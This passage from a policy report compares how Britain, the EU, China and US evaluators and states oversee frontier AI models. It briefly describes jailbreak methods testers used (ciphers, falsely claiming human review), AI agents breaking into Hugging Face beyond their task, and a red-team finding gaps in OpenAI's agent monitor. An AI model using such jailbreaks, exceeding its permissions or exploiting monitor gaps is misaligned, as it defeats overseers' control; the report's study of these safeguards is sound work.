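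The government could still act almost as quickly if emergency orders expired after 14 days unless a court or another department confirmed them. Under that rule, the Fable order would have needed confirmation by 26 June, the day Lutnick began to loosen it.

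## Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's expert panel

The United States used its power over exports to restrict Fable 5, but that power is most useful to the country where a developer is based. Britain and the European Union mostly oversee models built elsewhere, and they do so in nearly opposite ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large technical staff and tests models itself, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. The EU's scientific panel of outside experts has less capacity to run tests, but it advises a regulator that can demand information, have a model withdrawn and fine its developer.

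### How AISI gets its models and what it tests

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading developers let the institute test their models before release, but only voluntarily, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Each developer therefore negotiates what the testers will see and when. OpenAI has given the institute versions of its models with the protections switched off, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards.

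Some of the tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Others measure how hard those safeguards are to bypass, as in the weeks of testing before Fable 5's launch.

A tester needs constant investment to keep its tests hard enough for new models, as AISI's hacking tests show. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, cited AISI's finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, and most of the newest models were well above the trend. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools later broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.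 Once models pass the hardest test, the institute can no longer use it to tell a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The institute says its budget is £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October. Few overseers of frontier AI have comparable resources, and OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff.

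The institute does not depend on developers for its budget, but the British government has other ties to them. The same Treasury package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Neither arrangement involves AISI directly, but both give ministers more reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the institute may have to criticise.

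Narayan listed AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had taken serious unintended actions during tests. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the activity, investigated and published the results, and is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A developer could reasonably ask about those controls before handing over an unreleased model, especially one with its safeguards removed.

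### Safeguards that developers changed

The best evidence of AISI's influence comes from two accounts that developers published in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that the institute had spent months attacking the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by fixing parts of its software, changing how it enforced its rules and retraining some of its classifiers.

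Anthropic described similar work with AISI and its American counterpart. The testers got past Anthropic's safeguards by hiding requests in ciphers and by falsely telling the model that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations well enough to avoid detection. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards, because patching that one technique would not have stopped similar attacks.

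Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, so their accounts may be too favorable to everyone involved. But the accounts link specific discoveries by an outside tester to specific technical changes, and those changes reached the public products. No one has published that much detail about the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested.

The companies wanted to fix these problems anyway. A jailbreak is embarrassing, and fixing one usually costs much less than postponing a launch. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the tester and the developer largely wanted the same thing, so the developer had little reason to resist. These cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen if AISI concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed.

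### Washington interrupts the supply

AISI's access to new models proved easy to interrupt in September 2026, though neither the institute nor the developers appear to have wanted this. Anthropic first withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, called this the agency's second blow that month.

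The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June. So either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government had previously given British testers access once the Americans had finished.

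Narayan told Parliament that the British government had worked with the developers and the US government for several weeks to keep AISI's access, including at the United Nations and at a gathering that the King hosted in Scotland. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

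Launches went ahead during the short interruption. Mythos 5.1 reached its American customers without a British test, and the companies did not need AISI's results to release a model. The British government had to use some of its influence with Washington to restore an arrangement it had taken for granted. A tester in that position may also hesitate to publish a finding that would anger a developer or the White House, though nobody has shown that AISI has softened a report.

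### What the Commons committee recommended

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's statement, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence on AI safety. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and AISI appeared after them.

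Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises AISI's expertise but points out that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. More funding might help AISI detect more of those disagreements, but funding alone would not give it a way to win them.

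The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, which the table groups by stage.

| Stage | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk |
| Development | A statutory power to obtain models; independent checks of safety claims; controls on training, internal use and containment |
| Release | Evidence of safety beforehand; powers to restrict or halt a release; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
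| After an incident | Mandatory reporting; liability and compensation; protection for whistleblowers |

The committee makes recommendations for each gap and suggests Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. The convention could come in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

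A general duty to prevent harm is attractive because Parliament would not have to predict every dangerous ability in advance. British employers already have a similarly broad duty towards their workers. But a developer cannot know how much testing is enough until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable, and the lack of such a decision is the first gap on the committee's list. The committee thinks the government should make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

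Its attention to irreversible releases is also sensible. The American review framework exempts open models, and the committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A British rule could cover a company that offers such a model in Britain, but it could not stop people there from downloading a copy that someone else posted abroad.

Britain would also have to decide who enforces any new powers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates their work. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to the often smaller organisations that use their models. Giving AISI a right to obtain models would help it study the risks but would not help a person harmed by one of them.

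Select committees can only advise. By convention, the government replies to their reports within two months, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due around mid-January 2027.

### The government's case for staying voluntary

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin reported that Reynolds feared Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step. He also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own. Officials also worried that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models.

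The argument about lost access is serious. Developers could launch late in Britain or not at all, and British companies would fall behind competitors abroad. Companies also give the institute much of its information voluntarily, and they might start providing only what a law required.

That argument weakened in September, when AISI lost access to new American models even though Britain had no such law. A legal duty would not have removed the pressure from Washington, but it would have given developers a reason to resist and Britain something to negotiate with.

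Reynolds's claim about a single country is too strong if he meant it literally. California is only a state, and it already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though it has the advantage that many developers are based there. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that legal power, but a developer would comply only if the British market were worth more to it than the cost and delay of testing.

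The government is open to some new rules. Narayan wrote that ministers were considering how a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could help identify and report near misses involving AI. The bill mainly protects essential services such as energy and health. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm about a week or less before Reynolds ruled out making it compulsory.

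### The European Union's chain of powers

The European Union has already given a regulator many of the powers that the Commons committee found missing. Its 2024 AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

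Article 51 presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is not risky enough to count. The Commission can also add an unusually capable model trained with less computing power, which matters because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

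Enforcement belongs to the Commission's AI Office, and a scientific panel of independent experts can prompt it to act.

| Step | Article | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | The panel may send a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk group |
| Information | 91 | The Commission may demand documents and other information from the provider |
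| Evaluation | 92 | The Commission may test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code |
| Measures | 93 | The Commission may require the provider to obey the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines | 101 | The Commission may fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

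For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers can be fined for breaking their duties, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

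The steps do not have to happen in this order. The AI Office can demand information without an alert, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, so an investigation can begin without the panel. The panel cannot force an investigation, because Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel is an advisory body, but the Commission can act on its advice.

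The Act also does not create a licensing regime, though the Commission can intervene after a release. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they give the AI Office a safety report on a new model by about the time of release. The code doesn't require them to wait for a reply before releasing the model. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

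The Act leaves a bigger gap around internal use, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face break-in may therefore have been outside the Act. The Commons committee's proposed controls on training and internal use would go further than the European law.

### Who sits on the panel

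The Commission's March 2025 rules allow up to 60 experts on the panel, serving renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them from applicants to an open call. The AI Act requires them to have relevant scientific or technical expertise and to be independent of AI providers, and the Commission must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography.

A panel of sixty experts could include specialists in almost every serious risk, which a four-person board committee cannot. But its members have other jobs, whereas AISI's specialists test models full time. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, but it has to justify the request. An expert who suspects that a new model could help design a pathogen might therefore have to rely on published results or the public version of the model to make a convincing case for requesting more.

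The AI Office had more than 125 staff of its own in 2025, according to the Commission, a total similar to AISI's. But that number includes lawyers, economists, administrators and people who promote the use of AI in Europe. The office must also write guidance and help national authorities apply the rest of the Act. Its capacity to evaluate frontier models is probably much smaller than the total suggests.

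### How far the Commission has used its powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them with fines was due to start a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but kept the August 2026 date for fining providers of general-purpose models.

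It is unconfirmed whether the panel has issued a qualified alert since then, whether the AI Office has formally demanded information, or whether the Commission has fined a provider. Four months without fines would prove little. The law encourages the AI Office to talk to a provider before making a formal request or requiring a measure, and the provider may change its plans during those talks without any announcement.

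The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, gives some idea of how long enforcement against AI developers might take. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million, two years later. In that time, a developer may replace a frontier model several times.

The Commission was much faster in April 2024, when TikTok launched an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them within days. In August, TikTok made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission never fined the company over the scheme, so counting only fines would leave out one of the Commission's clearest successes.

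Political will may be harder to find for AI, because most of the affected companies are American. Weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. If the Commission ordered the recall of a leading American model, it would have to expect a stronger reaction.

### Candour or compulsion

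OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had given AISI unreleased safeguards and explained how the safeguards worked. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that developers share more with a tester that has no veto. The European Commission can demand source code, but would find it much harder to make an engineer mention the weakness that worries her most. A company that expects a fine will also want its lawyers to read every answer first.

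But candour is useful only if someone can act on it. AISI can persuade a developer to repair a classifier, and it can warn ministers, but they have no statutory power to stop the release. The AI Office can act against a developer that disagrees if it has enough information to justify the action. The British arrangement is therefore better for finding flaws that a company is willing to fix, and the European one is better for the rarer cases where a company refuses.

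Britain could take an intermediate step by giving AISI a legal right to test models but no power to stop them. The Commons committee lists these as separate gaps, so Parliament could fill only the first. Developers would still have less to fear from AISI than from a licensing authority, and they could no longer end its access simply because someone asked them to. They might become more guarded if ministers later let another body act on AISI's findings, but that risk already exists because AISI advises the government.

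The EU could improve its arrangement by hiring more testers and giving the panel routine access to the safety reports that developers send to the AI Office. The experts could then examine those reports before they had grounds for an alert. If the Commission also published the number of alerts and its reasons for acting or not acting on each one, outsiders could tell whether it took the panel's advice.

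Neither change would settle what happens when the US government objects. If the White House repeated its September request and extended it to Europe, a developer that refused the Commission access to a model could be fined up to 3% of its turnover. If it granted access, it would risk displeasing the US government, which took Anthropic's two newest models offline in a single evening.

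## China's registration of generative AI services

China requires developers to get official approval before offering most AI services to the public, so it has a working licensing regime. Neither Britain nor the European Union requires such approval before a model is released. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and chief online censor, runs the licensing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the procedure, according to the CAC's latest public notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

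### Which services need approval

The Chinese name for the procedure, *beian*, means putting something on record, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classifies it as approval before market entry, because a company that does not complete it may be unable to launch. The first binding rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news or video app. A second set added AI-made images, video and voices. In August 2023 the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued with six other authorities, extended the system to chatbots and other generative AI.

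Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The rules do not define either phrase. Pi and colleagues found that in practice officials apply them to all AI services open to the public, including those developed abroad.

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA translation) exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) also lists internal research and use as outside the rules. A Chinese company could therefore train a dangerous model and let its own staff use it for months without filing anything. The unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face break-in would not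 have needed a filing either.

Companies that build a product on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration, which provincial offices handle. These offices had registered 955 products by the end of October. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch as soon as they have connected a model.

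### From application to register

A company that wants to offer its own model goes through four steps:

1. It tests its training data, model and safeguards, and writes a security assessment.
2. It applies through the provincial office of the CAC. The application includes its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials then discuss the application with the company and test the model, sometimes over several rounds. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage.
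3. The national CAC reviews the application, and other national authorities may take part. Several of them reviewed an in-car assistant for Mercedes-Benz, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*.
4. The CAC adds the service to its public list and gives it a number, which the service must display to users.

Since November 2025 the tests have followed a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It is officially only recommended, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that companies have to meet in practice. The table gives its main numbers, taken from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

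| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
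| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Under the requirement in the last row, a company cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The questions must cover China's political system, history and beliefs, and the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

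Companies write their own test questions, within limits set by the standard. For example, a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting subversion. A model that failed all 50 but answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5% on the full bank and pass easily. Officials also run their own tests, so they would probably catch such a model.

An average is still a poor test for rare but catastrophic abilities, because 999 harmless answers would not make up for one that gave a user working instructions for a biological weapon.

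Some of the companies that take these tests also helped write them. The standard's drafters include DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. These companies know what a test can measure, but they also have an interest in tests their models can pass.

### How strict the review is in practice

Cui (2025) reported that the register had 64 services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and grew by almost 500 in the next ten months. The review does not stop companies from launching AI services in large numbers.

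Registration does make companies wait. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). By comparison, the American government's request delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by only 12 days.

Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. The CAC listed the service on 15 July 2026 with six others that run on phones, according to *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (Yicai, 2026). *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Apple would work with Alibaba and Baidu. The need for Chinese partners may explain part of the delay. It is not publicly known what officials asked Apple to change.

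The CAC's notices list only completed filings. They omit the changes that officials required and the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. Many corrections probably happen during discussions with provincial offices, but the CAC publishes no count of them, unlike the administrators of the US surveillance court.

Local governments also have reasons to want more approvals. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Beijing runs four free "service stations" that check applications before companies submit them. City officials plan to let the stations register some products themselves, and to judge the stations each year partly on how many they register (Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026)). Officials will also check product quality, which should discourage the stations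 from approving everything.

The review may also miss new models behind existing services. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing among more than a thousand services. Developers surely updated more than one model in that time. The standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, so a much more capable model might reach the public with no new official test.

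Punishments are easier to document than refusals to register a service. The first phase of a national campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Officials in Beijing removed 57 apps. App stores check that services have complied before listing them, and the founder of a companion service called Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated (Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026)). None of these examples involves a leading developer that had to hold back a new model.

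### What the review looks for

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The table shows how many test questions a company must write for each group. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can distribute the rest of the 2,000 questions as it likes.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to pornography | 8 | 400 |
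| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

Violations of the Party's core socialist values make up only eight of the written standard's 31 types, and some of the eight, such as promoting terrorism, would worry most governments. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, describes the filing process as primarily a test for these violations, which is too strong as a description of the written standard. But the standard does give them extra weight by requiring companies to have at least 200 blocked keywords for each of the eight, compared with 100 for each type of discrimination and no set number for the other groups.

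The political controls affect what chatbots tell people. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were asked questions in Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three followed the government's line on the political system and territorial claims. The filing review is probably only one reason, because Chinese companies must also follow older censorship laws.

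The 31 types do not explicitly include hacking ability, biological weapons, deception of a model's overseers or loss of human control. A dangerous answer might still count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but the tests check whether a model's answers are acceptable, not what it can do with its safeguards removed. The most relevant parts of the standard are security rules that require companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger, and to keep their training systems separate from those that serve users.

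An earlier version, a February 2024 technical document that CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came slightly closer to the concerns of frontier AI researchers. One sentence told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard dropped that sentence. This probably made little practical difference, because the sentence came with no test or pass mark, but the new standard could have added one.

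Other Chinese rules are starting to address these risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen its monitoring and assessment of AI risks, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). Three national agencies have issued guidance on AI agents, and China's standards body is developing a mandatory security standard for them. These measures have not yet closed the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of national rules published in October, concludes that the Chinese system covers AI output more completely than any other but covers agents "not at all".

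### Restraint on developers or control by the state?

Chinese and foreign scholars disagree about what the system mainly does, but the disagreement does not simply follow national lines. Pi and colleagues, who work in Germany, Britain and China, describe it as a real barrier to market entry that also serves as industrial policy. They do not assess whether it works, and they doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed documents submitted to them.

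Others emphasized political control more. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, described the rules as an attempt to protect the Communist Party while keeping Chinese models competitive. CSET (2025) concluded that the safety standards reflect leaders' concern about content the Party finds objectionable. It also questioned how far companies would follow the standards in the rush to develop new models. Poor compliance would weaken the system both as a restraint on developers and as censorship.

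ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used the register to argue that Chinese AI is "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Private companies have dominated model development and deployment since 2023. This is good evidence that the state does not run the industry, but the companies could still have to obey state censors.

Separating the product from the model makes these views easier to reconcile. The system restricts what a large developer's chatbot may tell the Chinese public, and a company that ignores it risks losing access to the market. It places few limits on how capable a model the company may train or how its staff may use that model.

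Open models widen this gap. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the research institute Stanford HAI points out that anyone can then run these models outside the developer's app. Someone who offers one to the public in China still has to file, but a user abroad does not. Leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to stop publishing weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on the country's most advanced models.

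A binding review can therefore miss important risks. The CAC can stop a release, but the standard it follows does not test for dangerous abilities. Britain's institute runs such tests but has no power to block a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues for separate policies on the most capable models.

China could also add dangerous-capability tests to the existing standard. These would quickly become binding because companies already need approval to launch. The tests would need a strict limit for each danger instead of a 90% average, and officials would need the expertise to check the results. Testing would also have to begin before internal use, which the 2023 Measures exempt.

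## Outside evaluators and legally required audits

In the United States, private research groups test models for the dangerous abilities that China's licensing review does not cover. Since mid-2026, some have also examined how developers supervise their own AI agents. These groups usually work inside a company at its invitation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require more than this, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

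### Six days inside OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether people can control them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

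OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and raised the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity there.

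OpenAI had more control over the questions. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated or whether its planned repairs would help. OpenAI added the question of whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was worth asking, but a yes would also shift some blame from the models to the test.

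OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators wrote that they had marked any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There were over a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators were slow to notice some of the agents' errors and expected that others remained.

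The evaluators also discussed their relationship with OpenAI openly. They knew that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and they wrote that this influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who wants to be invited back faces the same pressure, and most would probably not admit it.

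A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies refused, the commenter wanted a law requiring them to grant it after serious incidents. METR had also called for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

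### Three weeks with the monitoring system

In a second, narrower but more detailed review, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent 21 July to 11 August testing the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. They reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) that they could read the company's code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found that the system did not cover all of the agents' activity and had several weaknesses that an agent could in principle have exploited.

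Their full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a shorter account on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. That delay is defensible, since a detailed list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker and perhaps a misbehaving agent.

OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR had not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company also now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The reviewers probably deserve credit for some of the repairs. The wider monitoring is harder to attribute to them, because OpenAI was already changing the system during those three weeks and the Hugging Face attack had given it an obvious reason to do so.

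### Longer stays

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may report publicly what the company refused. Transluce takes no payment apart from computing and office facilities.

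The agreement also gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee an outside source of information. Transluce will send the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring it disputes over access. This partly makes up for the committee's lack of known staff, at least on the subjects that OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders study.

However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, the committee could have read evaluators' findings about the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack, but the public could not have.

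In October, Anthropic went further by giving METR the same access to its internal systems as an employee (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of such access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the pilots do not keep that promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Neither Altman's promise nor September's Joint Commitment has legal force, so outsiders can do little about a shortfall except complain.

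### What three states require

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Their main duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's guide (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), reports that New York counts only models that also had computing costs above $100 million.

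Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. California and Illinois define these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's threshold is 100 people. California and Illinois also legally protect employees who report dangers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
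|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
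| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

New York's new office can also write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment greatly reduced the state's fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

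The remaining fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company up to about €15 million.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer obeyed the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. Supporters also wanted audits in the California and New York laws but failed to keep them in, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

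An audit of this kind can only be as demanding as the framework it checks. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, mostly covers models released outside the company. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But a company that promises very little about internal use could still pass its audit.

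### California's first year

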